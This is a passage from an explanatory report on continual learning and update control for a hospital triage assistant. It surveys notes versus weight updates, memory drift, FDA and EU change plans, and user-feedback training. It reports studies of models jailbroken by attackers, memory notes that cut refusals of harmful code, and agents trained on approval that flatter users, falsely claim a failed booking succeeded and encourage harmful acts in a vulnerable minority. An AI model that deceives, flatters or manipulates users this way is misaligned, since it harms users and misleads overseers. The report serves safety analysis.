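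HunterJay concedes that models are not yet very good at writing or using notes. A model writing notes has to guess what a fresh copy of itself wouldn't know, and some models bring up notes where they don't belong. HunterJay proposes training this skill before deployment. A model would finish a task and write notes, then a new copy would use them to attempt similar and dissimilar tasks. The reward would depend on how well both did, minus a penalty for length. HunterJay had not tested this.

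### Readable and bounded updates

The safety argument for notes rests on two distinctions from *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in the forum series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* by Subramani, Arike and colleagues. The post calls updates unbounded if they let an agent drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested before release. It calls them legible if people can read what the agent has learned, and inscrutable if they can't. Both distinctions are matters of degree. Notes tend to be bounded and legible, and weight updates tend to be unbounded and inscrutable, though researchers may find ways to interpret some weight updates.

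Subramani and colleagues think bounded, legible updates are much safer because overseers can see a worrying change in a text file and remove the memories responsible. With inscrutable updates, overseers would have to infer the change from the agent's behaviour. Legible updates also let overseers filter what the agent retained, instead of only what it encountered.

The posts also give reasons to doubt this approach. An agent can copy text files more easily than weights, so bad lessons may spread more easily. Tests before release become less informative once an agent has months of memories that nobody could realistically simulate in advance. The hardest work, such as original mathematics, may require weight updates, in which case agents that learn only through text could lose out commercially. This last objection matters little for a triage line, which mostly needs to apply existing medicine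 to local circumstances.

A bigger problem for the hospital is that readable notes are only useful if someone reads them. If one call in ten produces a note, the line will gain more than 18,000 notes a year. Fixing the weights also limits the assistant only loosely, because some prompts can still lead the model to give a lot of terrible advice. An adapter is harder to read than a note, but the hospital can remove it just as quickly if it is willing to lose all the adapter's lessons at once.

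### Weight updates against a log in the prompt

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) compared learning through weights with learning through text. The defender, Qwen3-8B, received a system prompt containing several rules, and a second model, the attacker, tried to make it break them. The attacker had up to three attempts per scenario and adjusted its approach after each. A program checked whether the defender had kept the rules. The defender faced 100 scenarios in five successive groups of 20.

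One version of the defender learned only through its prompt, which accumulated the attackers' messages and the checker's feedback. The others trained an adapter while the defender kept working. Two of these used policy gradients with pass-or-fail rewards. A third used self-distillation, which trained the model to match the probabilities it produced when the feedback was in its context.

Let *M*(*j*, *k*) be the success rate on group *k* after learning from group *j*. Forward transfer is the average of *M*(*j*, *k*) over groups the defender had not yet met (*k* > *j*). Forgetting is the average drop from the best result on a group to the final one:

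Forgetting = ¼ Σₖ₌₁⁴ [ maxⱼ≥ₖ *M*(*j*, *k*) − *M*(5, *k*) ]

The results, averaged over nine trials, were:

| Method | Forward transfer (%) | Forgetting (points) | Final success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
| Feedback in the prompt | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| Policy gradient (REINFORCE++) | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| Policy gradient (PPO) | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

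Self-distillation performed best by a wide margin, and the defender with feedback in its prompt finished slightly below the one that learned nothing. This is good evidence against pasting a log into a prompt, but much weaker evidence against notes like the one about dizziness, because nobody condensed the feedback into rules or searched it for relevant entries. When the prompt exceeded 20,000 tokens, the software dropped the oldest feedback, which may explain some of the forgetting.

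The task also suited training because the defender had to learn a general habit of putting its instructions above a persuasive user. Examples of earlier attacks may not help much against a new combination of rules. A hospital's new rule for callers on blood thinners is easier to write down than such a habit. When Wang and colleagues compared training with proper memory systems, using a separate model for each simulated user, the two performed almost equally.

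Training also needed careful tuning. CLaaS saves recent attempts and trains on them repeatedly. With REINFORCE++, final success rose from 31.2% to 43.9% when each attempt was used for up to 25 updates instead of one, but training collapsed at 50. A hospital would have to find such limits without experimenting on its callers.

### Combining an adapter with retrieval

A hospital could also use both methods. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, give each user an adapter for lasting habits and a store of up to 50 past interactions for details the adapter has failed to learn. For each new batch of interactions, the system calculates a score

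*S* = −log(*p*(adapted) / *p*(base)) + α log *p*(base)

where *p*(adapted) and *p*(base) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the user's actual text with and without the adapter. The first term favours text that the adapter has not yet learned to predict. The second filters out gibberish by favouring text that the base model finds plausible. SPRInG trains the adapter on the top-scoring 30%, then rescores those interactions together with the old store and keeps the ones that still score highest.

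When a request arrives, the system searches the store and ignores matches below a threshold. If any matches remain, the model calculates next-token probabilities twice, with and without the retrieved text, and averages them. For example, if the model gives "tonight" a probability of 0.2 without a retrieved case and 0.8 with it, the average is 0.5. One misleading case therefore has less influence than it would in an ordinary prompt.

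Kim and Kim tested SPRInG on researchers' abstracts and shoppers' reviews, with 100 users for each. They used ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the person really wrote:

| Method | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 0.301 | 0.302 |
| Ordinary retrieval (latest period) | 0.301 | 0.276 |
| Adapter only | 0.324 | 0.313 |
| Adapter and averaged retrieval | 0.351 | 0.319 |
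| Full SPRInG, with the threshold | 0.350 | 0.326 |

Retrieval helped when the system combined it carefully with an adapter, but ordinary retrieval made the reviews worse. However, ROUGE-1 measures word overlap, so it is a poor guide to triage, where "go to hospital" and "do not go to hospital" share most of their words.

The score would also cause problems when a guideline changes. With α at 1, as in the experiments, *S* equals 2 log *p*(base) − log *p*(adapted). Suppose the new head-injury advice has a log probability of −3 under both models, giving it a score of −3. A routine answer that the adapter has already learned might have a log probability of −1 under the base model and −0.5 under the adapted one, giving it a score of −1.5. SPRInG would rank the routine answer higher and could leave the new guideline out of both the adapter and the store.

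### Drift with the weights fixed

Stored notes are part of a system's internal state, so its behaviour can drift even when its weights are fixed. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and summarising its strategies as text. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with the strategies in its prompt. It refused 54.4% of the requests, compared with 99.4% without the strategies, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Training the weights can also make a model refuse less, but this drop came from adding notes about programming to the prompt.

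Another of their experiments, which is closer to triage, used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, a model saw a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro took actions that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the records, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe response.

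The researchers wrote the records by hand to create this temptation, so the 60% is a poor guide to how often it would happen in a hospital. But a triage log could easily create the same temptation, because most callers have minor problems and callers usually welcome reassurance. The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent's behaviour stayed stable until about the sixtieth and then deteriorated sharply. Shortly before the deterioration, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

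Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Alignment Tipping Process* how success on easy cases can worsen performance on hard ones. Their agent could solve maths problems with a coding tool or by reasoning alone. Using the tool reduced its reward by 0.7, and reasoning alone reduced it by 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. If both methods solve an easy problem, reasoning alone earns a net 1.0 and the tool 0.5. On a hard problem, the tool earns more on average if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

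The agent's past choices and rewards stayed in its prompt. The researchers had trained a version of Qwen3-4B to use the tool. After five rounds of easy problems, its tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%, below the 50.3% that the model scored without that training. A triage assistant might similarly stop checking medical records after a winter of patients with colds, for whom the records made no difference.

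In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) found drift even with no attackers and no misleading rewards. They simulated about 4,000 interactions with an office assistant at a medical practice and tested eight memory designs. Every 200 interactions, they asked the same 40 questions without saving the answers, so harder questions could not explain a worse result. They counted an answer as a violation only if it was unsafe with memory, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe material could be traced to the stored text.

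Violations generally increased as memory grew. In this simulation and a similar one at a university, violation rates reached about 30–50% for designs that searched widely through old material, but often stayed at 10–20% for one that favoured recent entries. The questions were chosen because they had caused trouble in a pilot, but random questions showed the same trend at lower rates. In a test on real company emails, an assistant used an old postcode from memory although the current thread contained the correction. An old head-injury note could override a new guideline in the same way. Keeping only recent notes would reduce this risk, but the triage line would lose last summer's lessons about heatstroke before it needed them again.

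Simple safeguards help somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told models to treat memories as references and decide independently, the average unsafe rate in their hand-written cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved text before the model answers. It caught 97% of violations in the medical simulation, though its overall score implies that nearly half its alarms were false. A hospital may find it acceptable for the model to answer without notes after a false alarm.

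*DriftGuard* (2026) has a language model rewrite risky memories before the agent uses them. That seems unwise for clinical rules, since the assistant would follow wording that no doctor had approved.

### What deleting a note undoes

When the hospital deletes a note, the software can no longer retrieve it. If the weights are fixed and nothing else has changed since the hospital added the note, the assistant goes back to behaving as it did without it. Single lessons learned through weight updates are rarely this easy to undo.

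But the note's content may remain in other text. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' examples, a system merged emails about two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a summary that gave the range. The assistant then promised a third employee £20,000. Deleting either email would leave the summary in place. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can also make stored knowledge gradually less accurate, and proposes comparing that knowledge with a trusted record. If the hospital keeps its original notes and their sources, it can delete the faulty note and rebuild every summary that used it.

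The assistant may also have written new notes based on answers that the faulty note influenced. Removing most of them may not be enough. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that even a small fraction of biased memories could degrade agents' use of tools almost as much as a full set. When individually harmless notes cause harm as they accumulate, as in the medical-practice simulation, there may be no faulty note to find. The hospital would then have to clear the store or return to an earlier copy, losing good lessons as well.

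Deleting a bad note also doesn't change the deployment log, so a developer who later trains on the affected answers could put the mistake into the weights. Nor can deletion help people who have already called. If the software retrieved a bad note on six calls a day for ten days, 60 callers may have received bad advice. The hospital can find them and call them back only if it recorded which notes the assistant used on each call.

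## The case for changing the model only in tested releases

A hospital that has to call back 60 people because of one bad note might prefer an assistant that stays the same until somebody has tested its replacement. The log would still grow, and the developer could still train a separate copy of the model on it, but that copy wouldn't advise nurses until it had passed its tests.

### Why safety tests expire

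The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues for caution because evaluators usually test a model and report on it before the developer deploys it. The report is informative because the deployed model is the one the evaluators tested. If the model learns from use, people instead get a series of new versions that nobody has tested, and the report becomes less accurate with each one.

This can happen without an attack or a mistake. In the Initiative's example, a coding assistant learns about software vulnerabilities from security researchers with good reasons to discuss them, until it knows more about breaking into computers than it did when evaluators judged it safe. On the triage line, suppose testers find in January that the assistant recognises 950 of 1,000 emergencies. By the end of March, Cursor's five-hour schedule would have replaced that model more than 400 times, and the 95% figure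 would describe a model nurses no longer used. After an injury, investigators would also struggle to tell whether the original training or the later learning had caused it.

The developer could test every update. But in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, slides from February 2026, Chan argues that current evaluations cost too much to repeat continually and that a model may overfit to tests that are used repeatedly. The triage line also has few emergencies to test on. If 4% of its calls are emergencies, it gets 20 a day, or about four in each five-hour cycle. The developer can reuse old calls, but each reuse makes it more likely that the model has been tuned to those specific calls.

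Chan suggests metamorphic testing as one method that might still work. The tester changes a detail that should make no difference and checks that the answer stays the same. For example, the triage assistant should judge a call equally urgent whatever the caller's surname. The test needs no list of right answers, so it remains useful after a guideline changes. But an assistant that told every stroke patient to go to bed would also pass, because its advice would be consistent. Chan doubts such methods are enough.

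The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has four proposals of its own, none of which it considers fully developed:

- **Drift bounds** would keep a model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and trigger a new evaluation if it went further.
- **Update logs** would record what the model learned from use.
- **Compartmentalisation** would separate the parts of the model that produce safe behaviour from the parts that learn.
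- **Continuous certification** would replace a single approval with monitoring that regulators could follow as it happened.

Drift bounds are the easiest to try, but the choice of distance measure matters a lot. Suppose the hospital replays 1,000 old calls, 40 of them emergencies, and allows the advice to change on up to 2% of the calls. An update could stay within that bound and still get 20 of the 40 emergencies wrong. Compartmentalisation would be more reassuring, but nobody yet knows how to confine safe behaviour to one part of a language model. The Initiative also hopes researchers will learn to check after each update that the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour are intact, but says mature methods for this don't exist.

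The Initiative exempts retrieval and memory from its argument because a hospital can delete a harmful document. This exemption seems too broad, since notes alone made the coding agent that Shao and colleagues studied refuse far fewer harmful requests. A strict policy of tested releases would therefore test the model, its instructions and its notes together as one product.

### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

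In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that could improve every month. To address this, the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The manufacturer lists planned changes when it first applies to sell the device, together with the tests each change must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

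FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain. FDA's August 2025 reissue keeps the same three parts.

The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It must state whether software will make each change automatically or a person will review it first. It also distinguishes global changes, which are the same on every device, from local ones, which differ between hospitals or patients. For a local change, the manufacturer explains what conditions at the site justify it. The description also gives the expected frequency of updates, which can range from yearly to continuous.

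The *modification protocol* covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and deliver the update. Developers must not have access to the test data while training the model. They compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, using pass marks set in advance. If a version fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version.

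The *impact assessment* evaluates the benefits and risks of each change separately, then how the changes affect one another and their combined effects.

The FDA does not rule out automatic updates. It says they add complexity, suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what the software may change, and recommends discussing such plans with the agency before applying. So a PCCP could in principle authorise a form of online updating if the manufacturer could show that every permitted update would be safe. That would be hard to show for a system that repeatedly retrains all of a language model's weights on recent user activity.

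In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program recommends ventilator settings, and its manufacturer plans to retrain it for patients with a particular condition at different sites. If the retrained model meets the plan's criteria for outcomes and adverse events, the manufacturer can install it at the relevant sites without a new application. If the manufacturer has to use a different standard for correct answers than the one in the plan, it probably needs to apply again, even though the plan listed the change. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the current guidance, a change needs a new submission if the plan omits it or if the change can't meet the plan's methods or criteria.

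### European rules on systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has a similar mechanism for high-risk systems, a legal category that covers uses such as recruitment and medical triage. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

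Article 15(4) of the AI Act adds a duty that the FDA's plan does not state so directly. Developers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. Recital 155 says that monitoring after sale is key to dealing with these systems' risks in time, and calls for providers to report serious incidents, including deaths. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties. Deman (2026) argues in a student thesis, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, that the Act still leaves a gap around emergent bias, which arises while a system is in use.

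Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the new dates, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Annex III includes triage of emergency patients, so the hospital should probably plan for the earlier date, although the later one may apply if the assistant counts as a medical device.

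Article 43 is not in the sections of the Act that Cuatrecasas lists as postponed. That probably makes little practical difference, since a provider can hardly assess a system against requirements that don't yet apply.

### A change plan for the triage line

Suppose the triage assistant counts as a medical device in the United States, and its developer sells it to several hospitals. The developer's description of modifications might list three changes:

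| Planned change | Who makes it, where and how often | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the adapter to reduce needless trips to hospital | Developer's staff, at all hospitals, every quarter | No new kinds of advice |
| Adjust the assumed share of callers who have influenza | Software, at each hospital, every week | Between 2% and 40%, based on local laboratory results |
| Add an adapter for calls about infants | Developer's staff, only where infants make up over 15% of calls, at most twice a year | No effect on calls about adults |

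The influenza figure is a good candidate for automatic updating because it is a single number with an obvious range. The developer can test the assistant at 2%, 40% and several values in between before any hospital uses it, but nobody can test every set of weights that nightly training might produce.

For the quarterly retraining, doctors who have not seen the assistant's advice could use discharge letters to decide which callers had emergencies. The developer would seal 1,000 of these emergency calls for testing and train on others. At 20 emergencies a day, one hospital would need 50 days to collect the test calls, and longer if some outcomes never arrived.

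The main measure is sensitivity, the share of emergencies for which the assistant advises emergency care. Say the original version's sensitivity is 95%, and the plan requires good evidence that each new version's is above 93%. If a new version recognises 950 of the 1,000 emergencies, the lower 95% confidence limit on its sensitivity is

0.95 − 1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) = 0.939

or 93.9%, so it passes. With 940 the limit is 92.8%, and it fails. The lowest passing score is 943. The new version must also send fewer people to hospital needlessly, since that was the reason for retraining.

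Before the update, the developer tells nurses what has changed and puts the version number on their screens. It also keeps the earlier version ready. The rollback plan might require the developer to restore that version if, in a single week, the new one misses three emergencies that the earlier one recognises when run on the same cases.

The impact assessment would have to consider combinations of changes. In January the software might raise the influenza figure to 30% at a hospital that also uses the infant adapter. Each change may be safe by itself, but together they could lead the assistant to mistake a feverish baby's meningitis for flu. The developer should test the infant adapter with the influenza figure at its highest setting.

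Some changes would fall outside the plan. The developer would need a new submission to let callers use the assistant directly, without a nurse. The FDA reaches the same conclusion about a hypothetical skin-lesion program whose manufacturer wants to offer it to patients instead of clinicians. The new head-injury guideline is a harder case. The developer could list "updates to follow new guidelines" as a planned change, but the FDA might find that too vague, because nobody can specify a test for a rule that doesn't exist yet.

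### Bio-creep

The draft plan compares every version with the original because small losses in sensitivity can add up. Suppose the plan instead allowed each version to be one percentage point less sensitive than the one before it. After ten updates, sensitivity could fall from 95% to 85%, even though every version had passed its test. With 20 emergencies a day, the assistant would then miss three a day instead of one.

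Feng, Emerson and Simon, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. They simulated a series of updates to medical software under different approval policies. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies that gave no guarantee about the rate of wrong approvals. Two policies designed to control that rate also controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the beneficial changes.

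If the plan compares every version with the original and allows a loss of two points, the tenth update has to meet the same 93% minimum as the first, so losses across updates cannot add up to more than two points.

This also limits the damage from an unlucky test. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of harmful versions, and the developer submits 20 harmful versions. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If that version becomes the new standard, later versions only have to match it. If the original is still the standard, the next version has to make up the loss or risk failing. A developer would take five years to submit 20 versions quarterly, but about four days at the pace of Cursor's cycles.

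Comparing new versions with the original also has a weakness when the cases change over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. After the head-injury guideline changes, the original assistant is wrong about callers on blood thinners, and a new version could repeat the error and still match it. The developer therefore also needs a fixed minimum standard, measured on recent calls and against current guidelines.

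American law applies similar reasoning to new devices, up to a point. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer can get clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a PCCP, the manufacturer must compare its new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later submission, other manufacturers can use that version for comparison. Some creep is therefore still possible, but the FDA must review each step.

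### Drift between releases

A policy of separate releases doesn't by itself keep behaviour stable. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested four models that accept both text and images, and later tested their successors. They used the same 726 prompts each time, which 26 professional red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) had written to obtain help with illegal acts, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half the prompts included images. People then rated how harmful the answers were, giving 82,256 ratings in all. The share of attacks that succeeded changed as follows:

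| Older and newer model | All prompts | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

Two model families became easier to attack and two became harder. Different people rated the two generations, which may explain some of the change, but stricter raters alone would not explain why the rates moved in opposite directions. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often, which gave them more chances to produce something harmful. These models have since been replaced, and resisting misuse differs from giving good medical advice. Still, the study is fair evidence that a newer release can be worse in a way its users care about.

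The GPT results also show that the choice of test can change the conclusion. Tests with only text prompts would have suggested that GPT-5 was slightly safer than GPT-4o, even though attacks with images had become three times as successful. If the triage line later lets callers send photographs of rashes, a test made up of nurses' typed summaries could miss a similar decline.

On balance, though, this study helps the case for tested releases. Ford and colleagues could measure the drift because each model had a name and they could give each one the same prompts. A hospital could make the same comparison before switching versions and keep the old one if the new one did worse, but not if its only assistant had already changed overnight.

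### The cost of waiting

While the developer tests the next release, the current one keeps making mistakes, a drawback that even the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concedes. In the earlier example, the assistant made six more errors a day after the children's clinic closed. If the clinic closed the day after a quarterly release, the assistant would make about 540 extra errors before the next one. Not all of these errors would cause injuries, but a developer who cites the risks of a hasty update should count them too.

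PCCPs are meant to shorten the wait. When the FDA published its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the plans may not speed up changes, because they take substantial work before authorisation. It also worries that the FDA's reliance on individual consultations could produce inconsistent advice and discourage some companies.

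On the day the head-injury guideline changes, a hospital can switch the assistant off for head injuries and let nurses handle those calls using the new guideline. This avoids relying on either an outdated assistant or an untested one. Other calls continue as before, and the developer has time to test the new version properly. However, the nurses' work is slower, and the hospital has to know that something has changed. A new guideline has a publication date, but the hospital will notice a gradual rise in calls about infants only if somebody is counting them or statistical monitoring detects it.

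## Whether user reactions show that an answer was good

To update an assistant from its logs, someone has to decide which of the logged answers were good. Cursor judges by programmers' reactions, a hospital that uses an assistant to write notes starts from nurses' edits, and the developer in the change plan above waits for discharge letters. These kinds of evidence can lead to different judgments of the same answer.

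Approval is what the user expresses, such as a thumbs-up or a complaint. Later behaviour is what the user does with the answer, such as keeping it or editing it. The outcome is what happens to the person the answer was about. On the triage line, the nurse supplies the approval and the behaviour, but the outcome happens to the caller. Four calls might leave these entries:

| Call and advice | Approval | Behaviour | Outcome |
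|---|---|---|---|
| Man with pain below the ribs after dinner: antacid and rest | Thumbs-up | Nurse kept the advice | Heart attack |
| Feverish baby: emergency department now | Thumbs-down, "overcautious" | Nurse kept it because hospital policy required it | Meningitis |
| Woman with a twisted ankle: rest and ice | Thumbs-up | Nurse changed it to an X-ray because the woman insisted | Sprain |
| Dizzy woman of 71: doctor within 24 hours | None | Nurse changed it to the emergency department | Stroke |

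A developer who trained on approval would reinforce the antacid advice that missed the heart attack and discourage the advice that caught the baby's meningitis. Training on the advice nurses kept would correctly reinforce the meningitis advice, but it would still reinforce the antacid advice and would teach the assistant to order X-rays for sprains. The developer can judge all four answers correctly only by using the patients' outcomes.

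Suppose the assistant makes 12 errors in 500 calls each day, as it did before the children's clinic closed. Suppose also that nurses object to a third of the errors and to 5% of the correct answers. Each day they object to 4 wrong answers and about 24 right ones, and miss the other 8 wrong answers. An answer that draws an objection is about six times as likely to be wrong as the average answer, so a doctor should review it. But if the developer trains directly on the objections, six out of seven of them will push the model away from good advice.

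### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user approval failing to show that answers were good is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

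OpenAI trains these updates on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

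An example with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, a flattering one scores 0.7 for quality and 0.9 for approval, and the total reward is quality plus *w* times approval. The flattering answer earns the higher reward once *w* exceeds two-thirds. If *w* starts at zero and two changes each add 0.4 to it, the honest answer still earns the higher reward when the developer tests each change separately, but the flattering answer does when the developer releases both together.

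OpenAI's checks before the release did not prevent it. Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well.

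*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that users in the A/B test were also more likely to return to this version daily. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a discussion channel about sycophancy.

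The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. If users like flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them, and a test based on their ratings will show an improvement. The developer of a triage assistant would make the same mistake by rewarding advice that nurses accept and then reporting a higher acceptance rate as evidence of safety.

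By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because an earlier version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In its fuller account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates.

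OpenAI still learns from users' reactions. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback, without explaining how, and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits may be a sign of usefulness, but the sycophantic version had done well on daily returns. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the software that chose which GPT-5 model answered each request learned continuously from real use, including when users switched models and which responses they preferred, as well as from measured correctness.

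To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. This is encouraging, but developers can use this method only for faults that someone has already identified and learned to measure.

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, can favour agreement over accuracy when that feedback is imperfect. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed fully open models through every saved checkpoint and concluded that sycophancy arises mainly before preference training, when the model learns to predict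 general text and then to imitate selected answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence on both sides, including a study finding that 11 models often affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took and that preference datasets rewarded this kind of behaviour.

These findings are compatible if a model learns to flatter users early in training and later training strengthens the tendency. In that case, a hospital can't eliminate flattery by removing the thumbs-up button, though training on thumbs-up ratings could make it worse.

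### Training a chatbot to be loved

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured how a chatbot changes as its developer gives user approval more weight in training. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart, or "Love" reaction, to a message. About 0.1% of messages receive one. At that rate, the triage line would get one heart every two days. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. They then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3 70B, with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

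| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye over and over when a user's message was unclear. The 28% gain amounted to about 280 extra hearts per million messages, and it came with a considerable loss of helpfulness.

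Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts. Cursor's Composer had asked too many questions because its reward did not penalize them. On the triage line, the assistant has to ask a follow-up question to find out about the mother's slurred speech, but a nurse with callers waiting might well prefer an assistant that skips the question.

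Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts during A/B tests. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it penalised some correct refusals. The team warns that developers who used it alone would put too much weight on a positive tone. If nurses' ratings worked similarly, the hospital could accurately predict which advice nurses would like and still not know which advice was safe.

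### Harm aimed at a small group of users

More disturbingly, a model might behave well with most users and badly with the few who reward bad behavior. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users several months before the GPT-4o update. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process with the new version.

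In one of their four settings, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users rated the assistant badly for admitting the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging the harmful behavior.

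Williams and colleagues considered it unrealistic that every user of a therapy chatbot would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour, so they repeated the experiment with a population in which only 2% did. These users' background information implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' information implied independence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while responding appropriately to the vast majority.

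The reason is that an average reward is highest when the model gives each group what that group rewards. Suppose 98% of users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 40% of the time, while the other 2% approve of honest advice 40% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. The average approval for three ways of behaving would be:

| Behaviour | Average approval |
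|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 79.2% |
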